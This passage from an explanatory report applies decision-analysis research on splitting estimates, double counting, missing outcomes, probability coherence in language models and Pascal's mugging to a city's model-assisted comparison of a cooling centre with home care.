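| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four below 5,000. On the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole, so splitting gave them several hard questions instead of one. Errors in the same direction also compound, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

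MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting is worth trying when the quantity is very large and uncertain and the parts are easier to estimate. Plan B's 36,000 falls between their large and small quantities, but its parts are easier to estimate, because the city can look up the head count and knows the number of days. The score of +3 is small, and it isn't obvious that a model can judge the value of help with meals more accurately than the value of the whole day. The study therefore supports separating people, days and scores, but gives little reason to split the score into effects.

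The study covers only parts that people multiply. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, also recommends splitting an estimate into segments and warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

### Keeping the division from deciding the ranking

The simplest precaution is to ask for one overall score per cell, in points per person per day, and to allow decimals. The model can then account for the fact that someone who sleeps well is also less likely to fall. But the model may overlook an effect, so the request should include a checklist, such as sleep, comfort, safety, health and company. The checklist should be the same for both plans, because a longer list of benefits could still make one plan seem better.

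If readers want to know where the +1 comes from, the model can divide it among the effects afterwards, for example as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This doesn't change the total.

The city should also check how much the division matters. Pöyhönen recommends that analysts ask extra questions during the weighting, such as what happens if someone divides an attribute, and discuss any inconsistencies with the decision maker. A program can do the first half of this by scoring each plan at two levels of detail, in separate requests. Suppose the model gives help with washing, meals and medicines scores of 2, 2 and 1:

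| Plan | One score per day | Sum of three effects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cooling centre | 18,000 | 54,000 | 3.0 |
| B, home care | 36,000 | 60,000 | 1.7 |

Home care ranks first in both columns, but its total is twice the centre's in one and only 11% higher in the other. The city should publish both columns rather than their average, which would include any inflation from splitting. If the ranking had changed, the city would need ratings from people who have used the services to tell which column was more accurate.

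## How does double counting arise, and how can it be prevented?

Double counting means that the same gain or loss of welfare enters the total more than once, either because two entries overlap or because a score already includes a factor that the code multiplies in again. It can happen even when every score is right on its own, whereas splitting a day of home care into three effects inflates Plan B's total only if the three scores are too high.

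*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the grading of chatbot answers. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria and so gets the same credit three times.

### The same people under two labels

A model asked who would use the cooling centre might list "visitors", with a head count of 2,000, and "older people who come to the centre", with a head count of 1,000. If both groups get +1, Plan A's total rises from 18,000 to 27,000, because half of the visitors are counted twice. "Users" and "the public" can overlap in the same way.

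SafetyAnalyst can double count because its language model lists the affected people in free text. For a question about what set off the Rwandan genocide, its list includes the user, Rwandan citizens and the diaspora, genocide survivors and their families, and historical researchers. Many survivors are Rwandan citizens, and the user may well be a historian. This overlap is harmless if the entries cover different effects, since an answer could distress survivors in ways it doesn't distress other citizens. Double counting occurs when the sum includes the same survivor's distress under both labels.

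### A cause and its result

Suppose a daughter gave up her job to look after her mother, and home care would let her go back to work. A model could list her income, the end of her money worries and her better sleep as separate benefits. But the score for income presumably reflects what the money does for her, including the worries it removes, so the later entries partly repeat the first. The catalogue of harms that Li and colleagues wrote for SafetyAnalyst makes double counting easy because it lists lost income and chronic stress as separate effects, though one dismissal can cause both.

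A cause and its result sometimes deserve separate entries. In an example from the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, a young person who finds a minimum-wage job gains £10,456 a year, net of lost unemployment benefits. The guidance raises this to £25,094, because an extra pound is worth more to someone on a low income, and then adds £5,980 for the higher life satisfaction of people who have work. The addition is legitimate because the £5,980 comes from studies that hold income constant, so it excludes the wage's effect. A simple comparison of employed and unemployed people would have included that effect, and adding the resulting figure to the wage would have counted it twice.

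### One person's welfare inside another's score

Home care also helps the clients' families. Suppose the +3 consists of 2 points for the client and 1 point for her family's relief, perhaps because the description mentioned an exhausted daughter. If the city also lists 50 relatives at +1, the relief enters the total twice:

| Client's score | Relatives' score | Plan B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, including the family's relief | Not listed | 36,000 |
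| 2, for the client alone | 1 | 36,000 |
| 3, including the family's relief | 1 | 48,000 |
| 2, for the client alone | Not listed | 24,000 |

The extra 12,000 points do not change the ranking here, but double counting could. If the chance of recruiting carers were only 0.35, the correct total would be 15,750, less than the cooling centre's 18,000. Double counting would raise that total to 21,000 and reverse the ranking.

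The first two rows give the same total, but separate entries are better because they let the code use each client's actual number of relatives. Some clients have no family, and others have three children who take turns visiting.

If the mother is happier because her daughter looks less tired, that is a gain in the mother's own welfare and can stay in her score. The city can test whether the model separates this gain from the daughter's own welfare by changing a detail the mother doesn't know. Suppose the daughter hides her back pain from her mother, and the description now adds that the carer's visits would ease it. If the mother's score goes up, the model is including the daughter's welfare in it.

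### A factor in the score and again in the arithmetic

Double counting can make a total too low as well as too high. If a score already reflects a factor in full and the code multiplies by it again, the factor is squared in the total. For example, if the model has already lowered the score for home care from 3 to 2.4 because of the 0.8 chance that carers come, the code returns 28,800 instead of 36,000. The error is proportionally largest for unlikely outcomes, since a chance of 1 in 10 would count as 1 in 100.

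SafetyAnalyst's severity labels pack several factors into one word. Their definitions for harms combine these descriptions:

| Label | How widespread | How lasting | Effect on daily functioning or quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Isolated | Temporary, reversible | Limited interruption |
| Significant | Endemic | Acute, reversible with effort | Significant interference |
| Substantial | Widespread | Chronic, hard to reverse | Substantial impairment |
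| Major | Systemic | Persistent, irreversible | Destruction |

SafetyAnalyst's definition of a "major" harm includes "imminently threatening", and its formula multiplies the severity weight by a separate immediacy weight, so the immediacy of such a harm can count twice. This has little effect in practice because the fitted weights for the top three severity levels are equal. The formula doesn't count the people affected, so the spread of a harm can influence the result only through the severity label, which is a reason to keep spread in the severity definitions.

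The city's formula already includes head counts and durations, so borrowing these labels could count both twice. Suppose the city converts the labels to 1, 2, 3 and 4 points a day, and a plan gives some people a mild daily headache. If 10 people are affected, the harm is isolated and gets 1 point. If 2,000 are affected, it is widespread and could get 3 points, although each headache is the same. After the code multiplies by the head counts, the second harm is 600 times as large as the first, when it should be 200 times as large. Duration could be counted twice in the same way if a headache that lasts for months moves up from "temporary" to "chronic" before the code multiplies by the number of days.

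It is also unclear which label fits a harm that is isolated but irreversible, such as a single death. Only the last column of the table resembles a welfare score, so a city that wants labels should define them by that column alone, for one person on one day.

### Rules from cost-benefit analysis

Government analysts face the same problem when they put a money value on policies. What Works Wellbeing, a British research centre, quotes a rule from an earlier edition of the Green Book, the UK government's manual for comparing policy options. The rule says that analysts must not count the same benefit twice by valuing it with two different methods.

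The wellbeing guidance applies this rule to an imaginary programme that offers volunteering and job training to 10,000 young people:

- Analysts count the wellbeing that comes from volunteering only while the programme lasts. Volunteering may also help people find jobs later, but the wellbeing from those jobs already has its own entry.
- They may use an estimate of health gains to check the wellbeing estimate, but they must not add the two.
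- They value the reduction in crime with Home Office figures, which already include physical and mental health, and add no further wellbeing from lower crime.

The rule is hard to follow even here. The guidance's diagram lists the wellbeing gain from less fear of crime alongside the Home Office figures, but its text excludes that gain. It might be a separate gain for people who would never have been victims.

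The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) also covers payments such as grants, which cost the payer what the recipient gains. Analysts may enter both sides or leave both out. The choice doesn't change benefits minus costs, but it changes the ratio of benefits to costs. With other benefits of £30 million and costs of £10 million, the ratio is 3. Entering a £20 million grant on both sides lowers it to about 1.7. In a welfare total, the two sides need not cancel, because a pound may benefit a frail client more than the average taxpayer. The city should therefore score both.

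Under another of its rules, analysts lower their estimates of benefits by a general allowance for optimism, then shrink that allowance as they deal with specific risks. Similarly, if the city has already cut Plan B's total by 20% because such schemes often fail to find staff, it should not also multiply the total by the 0.8 chance of recruiting carers.

### Do quality-adjusted life years include lost earnings?

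Health economists have long argued about one possible case of double counting. They measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by the person's health. A year in full health counts as 1, and being dead counts as 0. The weights come from surveys, which may ask how many years of life people would give up to avoid a condition. If respondents think about the wages they would lose while ill, the weights already include lost income, and adding the earnings that a treatment restores would count that income twice.

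*An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations* reports that many economists, to avoid double counting, would leave out the productivity gained by preventing illness or death, while others reply that QALYs don't capture this gain.

The survey evidence is inconclusive. De Vries, Brouwer and van Baal (2024), in *Benefits beyond health in the willingness to pay for a quality-adjusted life-year*, cite a study in which 60% of respondents who were given no instructions about consumption and leisure considered them anyway. Their answers differed significantly from other people's, yet telling respondents to consider consumption and leisure made little difference. *Do the Washington Panel recommendations hold for Europe* cites a review that found the evidence inconsistent, and a Japanese study that gave people different instructions about lost income. The values in the Japanese study differed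 by at most 0.05, which its team considered negligible. A difference of 0.05 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it would be half the benefit of a treatment that raises a patient's quality of life by 0.1.

Official rules differ too. According to *A cost–benefit analysis framework for preventive health interventions*, the Australian committee that advises on drug subsidies leaves productivity out of its main analysis, partly to avoid double counting and partly for fairness. The article adds that QALYs generally seem to exclude productivity, whereas people may think of their income when a survey asks about the value of a life. Whether adding earnings counts them twice therefore depends on the question used to estimate the value of health or life. De Vries and colleagues note that even if the QALY itself excludes income, people may have income in mind when they say what they would pay for one.

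The city can at least specify in each request what a score should include, and keep a record of the wording. But since instructions had so little effect on survey respondents, the city should test whether they change the model's scores.

### Preventing overlaps

The most useful rule is to allow only one entry per person, period and outcome. A single score for the whole day covers the daughter's wages, worries and sleep, and the code can reject a second entry for her. The model has to score the final effect on her welfare, so income matters only through what it does for her. This also makes it easier to remember the drawbacks of going back to work, such as less free time.

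This rule works only if the program can identify whom each entry covers. Before any scoring, the city should divide everyone affected into groups that don't overlap, for example 1,000 older visitors and 1,000 other visitors. If the care agency hires a client's daughter, she needs one entry that describes her as both a relative and a carer. Comparing the total head count with the city's population will catch large overlaps, but not small ones or those offset by people left out of the count.

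Neither step stops the model from including the daughter's relief in her mother's score, or from adjusting the score for the outcome's probability. The request should therefore be for the score of one named person or typical group member, on one day, assuming the outcome has happened. It should leave out head counts and probabilities.

The city could also cap each person's total, for instance at 10 points a day. This would catch five overlapping effects scored +3 each, but it would miss all the examples above, because a client's 3 and a relative's 1 are far below the cap. Like a scale that stops at +10, a cap also hides real differences between very large gains. The 10-point limit is more useful as a trigger for someone to review any higher total before the code uses it.

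Another option is to ask a second model to look for overlaps. *CriterAlign* (2026) includes a prompt that does this for grading criteria. A new criterion is redundant if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, or if one is merely a narrower version of the other. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, combine a similar filter with a procedure that breaks broad criteria into finer ones. They had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers to difficult questions:

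| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No written criteria | 55.6% |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 42.9% |
| Refined and filtered criteria, equal weights | 70.0% |
| The same, with less weight for correlated criteria | 73.3% |

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the method changed several things at once. Giving correlated criteria lower weights helped in all four of the team's comparisons, but it would be wrong when adding up welfare. Shen and colleagues compare correlated criteria to two blood tests that both detect inflammation, which a doctor shouldn't treat as independent evidence. The gains of two home care clients are also correlated, because both depend on whether carers come, but each gain should still count in full.

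Weighting criteria by importance does not remove overlaps either. Yang and colleagues had a model set the weights by comparing criteria in pairs, which made scores more accurate than equal weights did. But three copies of one criterion would get equal weights, so if a fourth criterion were twice as important as each copy, the copies would together have 60% of the weight.

### When merging goes too far

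A filter that is too strict deletes real effects. "The visits make the client less anxious" and "the visits make her daughter less anxious" share most of their words, and a model could easily score one as covering 70% of the other. Deleting the daughter's entry when the client's score is 2 leaves Plan B with 24,000 points. That error is as large as counting the relief twice.

The rule about narrower versions is also risky. If the 400 oldest visitors do gain 3 points a day, Plan A's total rises to 25,200, but a filter that drops them as part of "visitors" would return it to 18,000. The right correction is to keep both groups and reduce the larger one's head count to 1,600.

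For similar reasons, *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes only exact duplicates from the grading criteria that a model writes from the viewpoints of several roles. It argues that a model may be biased in deciding what to merge, which applies equally to welfare. It also argues that similar criteria appearing across several roles are a sign of importance. The second argument doesn't apply to welfare, because a client is no lonelier when three roles mention her loneliness.

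Analysts can also leave out real effects out of caution. The wellbeing guidance cites Australian evidence of a 15% "spillover" within families when one person's mental health improves. However, it excludes 2,000 to 10,000 relatives from the youth programme's money total because nobody has measured the effect for this type of programme. It lists their gain separately as an important benefit without a money value. In the city's table, by contrast, a deleted entry would count as zero.

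The second model should therefore flag possible overlaps without deleting anything. For each pair of entries, it can check whether the people, the days and the gain are the same. Both entries stay unless all three match. If the city can't tell whether the clients' scores already include their families' relief, it can calculate the total with and without the relatives' entry. The totals are 48,000 and 36,000, and home care ranks first either way.

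## What if outcomes are missing or the probabilities do not fit together?

An outcome that nobody lists counts as zero, however bad it would be. Plan B's table lists two outcomes: carers visit every day, or the city cannot recruit any. But carers who go from home to home could also spread an infection. If the worst case left all 50 clients at −10, the bottom of the scale, for 3,000 days, they would lose 50 × 3,000 × 10 = 1,500,000 points.

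A missing outcome has to take its probability from an outcome already in the table. If q is that probability, the total changes by

```
change in W = q × (V_new − V_old)
```

V_new is the welfare total if the missing outcome happens, and V_old is the total of the outcome that gives up the probability. If the infection has a probability of 1.2%, taken from "no carers, no visits", V_old is 0 and the change is 0.012 × −1,500,000 = −18,000, which erases Plan B's entire lead. If the probability comes from the outcome in which carers visit, about 1.17% is enough to erase the lead.

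A missing outcome can also be a good one. A one-in-ten chance that the cooling centre stays open for another 90 days, and does as much good each day, would add 0.1 × 2,000 × 90 × 1 = 18,000 points to Plan A, which would also produce a tie.

Coarse probability labels cause a similar problem even when the list is complete. A 1.2% risk of infection should subtract 18,000 points from Plan B's total, but SafetyAnalyst's lowest label covers every probability under 30%. If that label's weight is close to zero, the infection barely changes the total. If the weight is 15%, the middle of the range, the infection subtracts 225,000 points.

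### What people leave out

The best-known experiment on missing outcomes is about cars that won't start. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible problems into branches. One group saw six kinds of problem, such as a weak battery or a faulty ignition, plus a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The researchers warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by a car not starting belonged to each branch.

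The same researchers give the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of delays to other problems, and another 39% to the three branches one of the shorter trees left out. Students with that shorter tree should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems". They attributed only about twice the original 7.8%, and assigned the rest of the 39% to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

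Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, however, found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: the missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may not believe the cover story. The results suggested that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and uncertainty about the branches sometimes made the problem worse.

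### How a list changes the probabilities

Describing an event in more detail can raise the probability that people give it. For example, they think death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" is more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Naming an event's parts, which they call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. People's probabilities sum to about 1 when there are two possibilities, but usually to more than 1 when there are three or more.

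Perhaps people take the naming of a cause as a hint that it is important. To test this, Tversky and Koehler let people's phone numbers decide the question. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, had to estimate what percentage of couples have three children. A phone number can't be a hint, but the estimates for the digits still summed to more than 100%.

The city could make the same mistake with the 0.2 chance that no carers come. If someone separately considers a strike, a bankrupt agency, a failed recruitment campaign and new visa rules, and gives each a chance of 0.08, the total chance that no carers come rises to 0.32. Plan B's total then falls from 36,000 to 30,600, although nobody has learned anything new about the plan.

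Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a related bias in which people's probabilities drift towards equal shares for all the events on a list. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be the hottest suggests seven. People tend to give Sunday a higher probability in the first case. Fox and Clemen's explanation is that people start from equal shares and adjust too little, and others have explained the splitting effect in attribute weights the same way. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but found that it depends more on context than expected.

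Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, treat an expert's answer as a mixture of the expert's underlying probability, this drift, and the influence of earlier answers. Without the influence of earlier answers, a simple version is

```
judged probability = λ/n + (1 − λ) × p
```

Here p is the underlying probability, n is the number of events on the list, and λ is the strength of the drift. Suppose λ is 0.2 and Plan B's list has five outcomes: daily visits with a probability of 0.8, the infection with a probability of 0.001, and three outcomes that change nothing. The judged probability of daily visits falls to 0.68, and that of the infection rises to about 0.041. Plan B's total should be 36,000 − 1,500 = 34,500, but with the judged probabilities it is 30,600 − 61,200 = −30,600.

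Drift towards equal shares is therefore most harmful for rare outcomes with high stakes. It lowers the estimated probability of daily visits by 15% but multiplies that of the infection by 41. A city that responds to the fault-tree experiment by adding every disaster it can think of may get a worse total than before.

### Do models have the same problem?

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two AI systems rather than people. It used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. In 100 items, the systems judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In the other 60, they judged whether medical research supported a yes, a no, or neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which label was correct. The answers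 to these ten questions have to fit together whichever label is correct, so the test needs no answer key.

One system was Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with public weights. The researchers took Qwen's probabilities from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", and separately asked it to state a probability.

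| System | Sum for the three labels (should be 1) | Average error for a label and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.14 | 0.064 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.71 | 0.293 |
| Qwen, stated probability | About 1.03 | 0.122 |

Jev's three probabilities summed to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's first-word probabilities erred in the opposite direction, favouring "no" for both a label and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. Even when sums average close to 1, individual items can have large errors, as the last row shows.

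Jev's sums resemble those that support theory describes in people, but neither system showed the unpacking effect. Naming the other two labels instead of writing "not X" lowered the probability slightly, by 0.05 for Jev and 0.06 for Qwen's first-word probabilities. This is weak evidence that omissions don't affect models, because every question began by defining all three labels. Naming two of them again added no new possibilities, whereas "the scheme could fail" leaves out the many ways it could fail.

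Stronger models may also do better. Li, He and Li ran Qwen without step-by-step reasoning, and cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite fitted together almost perfectly.

### Making the probabilities sum to 1

If all of Plan B's probabilities were 14% too high, its total would be about 41,000. If they were all too low by the same proportion and summed to 0.71, the total would be about 25,600. The city's program stops when the probabilities don't sum to 1. The simplest repair is *normalising*, which means dividing each probability by the sum of all of them.

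Normalising fully corrects the probabilities only if they are all too high by the same percentage, and errors may not follow that pattern. On average, Jev overestimated each label's probability by about 0.047. If the true probabilities are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, adding 0.047 to each and then normalising gives 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05, so the rarest outcome's probability is five times its true value. This example probably overstates the problem, because Jev's errors were smaller when it was confident. Still, normalising did not bring Jev's separate answers closer to those it gave when choosing among all three labels. The average gap was 0.091 before normalising and 0.096 after.

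Jhang tested whether it is better to ask about outcomes together or separately, using problems with three exclusive options and known correct probabilities. Averaged over four models, the results were:

| Request | Sum before normalising | Average error after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| All three together, with an instruction to sum to 100% | 102.6% | 8.7 points |
| All three together, without the instruction | 101.1% | 7.4 points |
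| Each option separately | 100.3% | 7.0 points |

Leaving out the instruction reduced the error, though only just significantly in statistical terms. Normalising helped most with the separate requests, where it cut the error from 8.4 points to 7.0. Separate requests and a joint request without the instruction did not clearly differ, so the city can choose the joint request, which takes one call instead of three. None of the methods was clearly better at identifying the most likely option.

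Asking for probabilities together may also help with detailed stories. An infection that spreads because an agency hid the first cases can't be more likely than an infection that spreads for any reason. Jhang compared the probabilities that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave to two things both being true and to one of them being true. When the models judged the statements separately, the combined statement scored 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher relative to the simple one than when they judged them together. That difference is small for a common outcome, but adding 2.3 points to the infection's probability would be more than enough to erase Plan B's lead.

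Neither normalising nor a joint request can reveal a missing outcome. Plan B's original probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, already sum to 1.

### Too many outcomes to list

The city can't simply list everything, because the number of outcomes multiplies with each new unknown. Each of four levels of heat can occur with each of four levels of staffing, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 outcomes, and in general k factors with l values each make l^k:

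| Factors | Outcomes with 3 values each | Outcomes with 4 values each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 |

In DeLLMa, Liu and colleagues treat the factors as independent. With ten factors of four values each, the model then estimates 40 probabilities instead of more than a million, and the code multiplies one probability for each factor to get the probability of any combination.

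Treating outcomes as independent ignores the fact that bad things tend to happen together. Suppose extreme heat and a long power cut each have a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But air conditioners strain the grid, so the probability of a power cut might rise to 0.5 in extreme heat, which makes the joint probability 0.05. Suppose the two together would close the centre, leaving the 2,000 people who rely on it each 5 points a day worse off for ten days, a total loss of 100,000 points. The expected loss is then 1,000 points if we assume independence, but 5,000 if we use the correct joint probability.

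The city can account for the most important of these links by asking for the probability of each power-cut value at each level of heat. If both factors have four values, that takes 16 probabilities for power cuts instead of four, which is still manageable for a few pairs of factors.

Drawing outcomes at random avoids listing them all but handles rare disasters badly. Suppose the model includes Plan B's 1.2% infection risk, so the two plans tie, and the code makes 64 draws. The chance that no draw includes the infection is 46%, and Plan B then appears to lead by about 18,000. If one draw includes it, Plan B's total falls by 1,500,000 / 64, or about 23,000, and Plan A appears to win. The method is right on average over many runs, but a city that runs it once will see a clear winner even though the plans tie. Reducing the typical error in the infection's contribution to 1,800 points would take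 more than 8,000 draws. Calculating that contribution exactly and using random draws only for the rest is much easier.

### Invented outcomes with vast stakes

A long list carries the opposite risk, that a made-up outcome decides the ranking. Suppose a consultant adds the possibility that two visitors meet at the cooling centre and later discover a cure that improves 8 billion lives by one point a day for 10,000 days. The cure would be worth 80 trillion points, so even at a probability of one in a billion it would add 80,000 points to Plan A and put that plan far ahead of home care.

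Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will pay, some reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. The problem follows from probability sensitivity, because anyone can make the stakes a thousand times larger by changing a word, while nobody can tell whether the probability should be one in a billion or one in a trillion.

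Some models can't output such small probabilities. Rafe and Das (2026), whom Li, He and Li cite, found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never reached 0 in 2.4 million answers. With a probability of 0.01, the cure would be worth 800 billion points.

Language models can also confuse the impossible with the unlikely. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities that 35 models assigned to different sentences. In the hardest condition, the models assigned higher probabilities to impossible sentences than to merely unlikely ones at least half of the time. For example, a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" is impossible but fits the topic, while getting one from "the explorer" is merely odd. Larger models did not reliably do better. This evidence is indirect, because the models had no training as assistants and the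 probability of a sentence is not the same as a forecast. But it does suggest that an invented outcome could seem more plausible just because its wording fits the plan.

There are four main replies to Pascal's mugging, and each has a cost.

The code could **discount small probabilities**, for example by squaring each one, which would make the cure worth less than a thousandth of a point. But the consultant can restore the 80,000 points by making the stakes a billion times larger, and large enough stakes can offset any weight above zero. Squaring also cuts the weight of a real 1% chance of a benefit to a hundredth of what it should be. A cautious risk-weighted rule has the further problem that it increases the weight of a small chance of the worst outcome.

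One option is to **ignore probabilities below a threshold**. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. This removes the cure, but the result depends on how someone divides the outcomes. Suppose each of the 2,000 visitors has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal accident on the way to the centre. The rule would ignore each visitor's risk but count the chance that at least one of them dies, which is nearly 10%.

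**Put a limit on value.** The code could replace an outcome's total V with

```
B × V / (B + |V|)
```

which never goes above B or below −B. If B is a million, the cure's contribution shrinks to a thousandth of a point. But the infection's total also shrinks, from −1,500,000 to −600,000, and an infection that harmed ten times as many people would count as only about 1.6 times as bad. The total therefore loses its scope sensitivity in exactly the cases where the most people are at risk.

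One reply is to distrust the estimate. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of being able to affect a huge number of people should fall in proportion to that number. Smith and Winkler's proposed adjustment for the optimizer's curse has a similar effect. If similar plans typically differ by 10,000 points and the estimate for the cure could be wrong by trillions, the adjusted value is almost the same as that of an average plan. Unlike the other replies, this one explains why the claim is suspicious. But it relies on assumptions about how often huge effects occur, and it could dismiss a real one. For example, a city that had only compared small schemes might reject a vaccine that would protect a whole country.

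A visit to the centre could also prevent the discovery of a cure, which is a good reason not to list only the possibility that it leads to one. The two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal, and a difference of one in a billion is worth 80,000 points.

For a city, distrust is probably the best of these replies, as long as it depends on the evidence and not on the size of the probability. Care agencies have records of infections, so even a 0.1% risk can go into the total. Nobody has evidence about how often a meeting at a cooling centre leads to a cure, so the code should leave that outcome out of the total and list it separately. The weakness of this rule is that it would also leave out a new kind of disaster, which has no record either.

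### Looking for what is missing

After drafting the outcomes, the city can check for omissions with little extra work by showing the list to a model in a new request and asking what else could happen. The request can include prompts such as "the plan stops halfway" or "the plan harms someone it was meant to help". Both plans should get the same prompts, which should cover good surprises as well as bad ones. It is unclear how much a better list improves decisions. In DeLLMa's fruit test, leaving out some of the unknowns lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 55.0%, but adding irrelevant ones also lowered it, to 56.7%. These differences are only six and four problems out of 120.

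The city should finish the list of outcomes and merge those that have the same effects before asking for any probabilities. A strike and a bankrupt agency both mean that no carers come, so they can share one line, with a description that mentions both so that neither is forgotten. Merging keeps the number of lines from inflating the chance of failure.

Some outcomes will still be missing, so each plan also needs a *catch-all outcome*, an entry with its own probability and score for everything not listed. The fault-tree experiment shows that people's guesses for this entry can be far too low, so past surprises are a better guide. If 3 of the city's last 60 care schemes ended in ways nobody had listed, the catch-all could get a probability of 5%. If those three schemes lost an average of 200,000 points, Plan B's total would become 0.95 × 36,000 − 0.05 × 200,000 = 24,200.

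This estimate is rough, since 60 schemes provide little evidence about disasters that happen once in a thousand. The probability of the catch-all should also differ between the plans. A 300-day scheme has more time to go wrong than a centre that is open for ten days, so using 5% for both would probably favour home care.

The most useful figure to publish is the smallest omitted probability that would reverse the choice. For a harmful outcome that takes its probability from "no carers, no visits", this is Plan B's lead divided by the points lost:

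| Omitted outcome of Plan B | Points lost | Probability that erases the lead |
|---|---|---|
| One client at −10 for 3,000 days | 30,000 | 60% |
| Ten clients at −10 for 3,000 days | 300,000 | 6% |
| All 50 clients at −10 for 3,000 days | 1,500,000 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 residents at −10 for 3,000 days | 30,000,000 | 0.06% |

The city can dismiss the first row, because only 20% can be taken from "no carers, no visits". For the second and third rows, it only needs to ask someone who knows about infections in home care whether the risk is clearly below 6% or 1.2%. The last row is harder, because few people can tell a risk of 0.06% from one of 0.006%. If the city can't rule out an infection that spreads so widely, it may do better to spend money on masks and testing for the carers than on refining the estimate.
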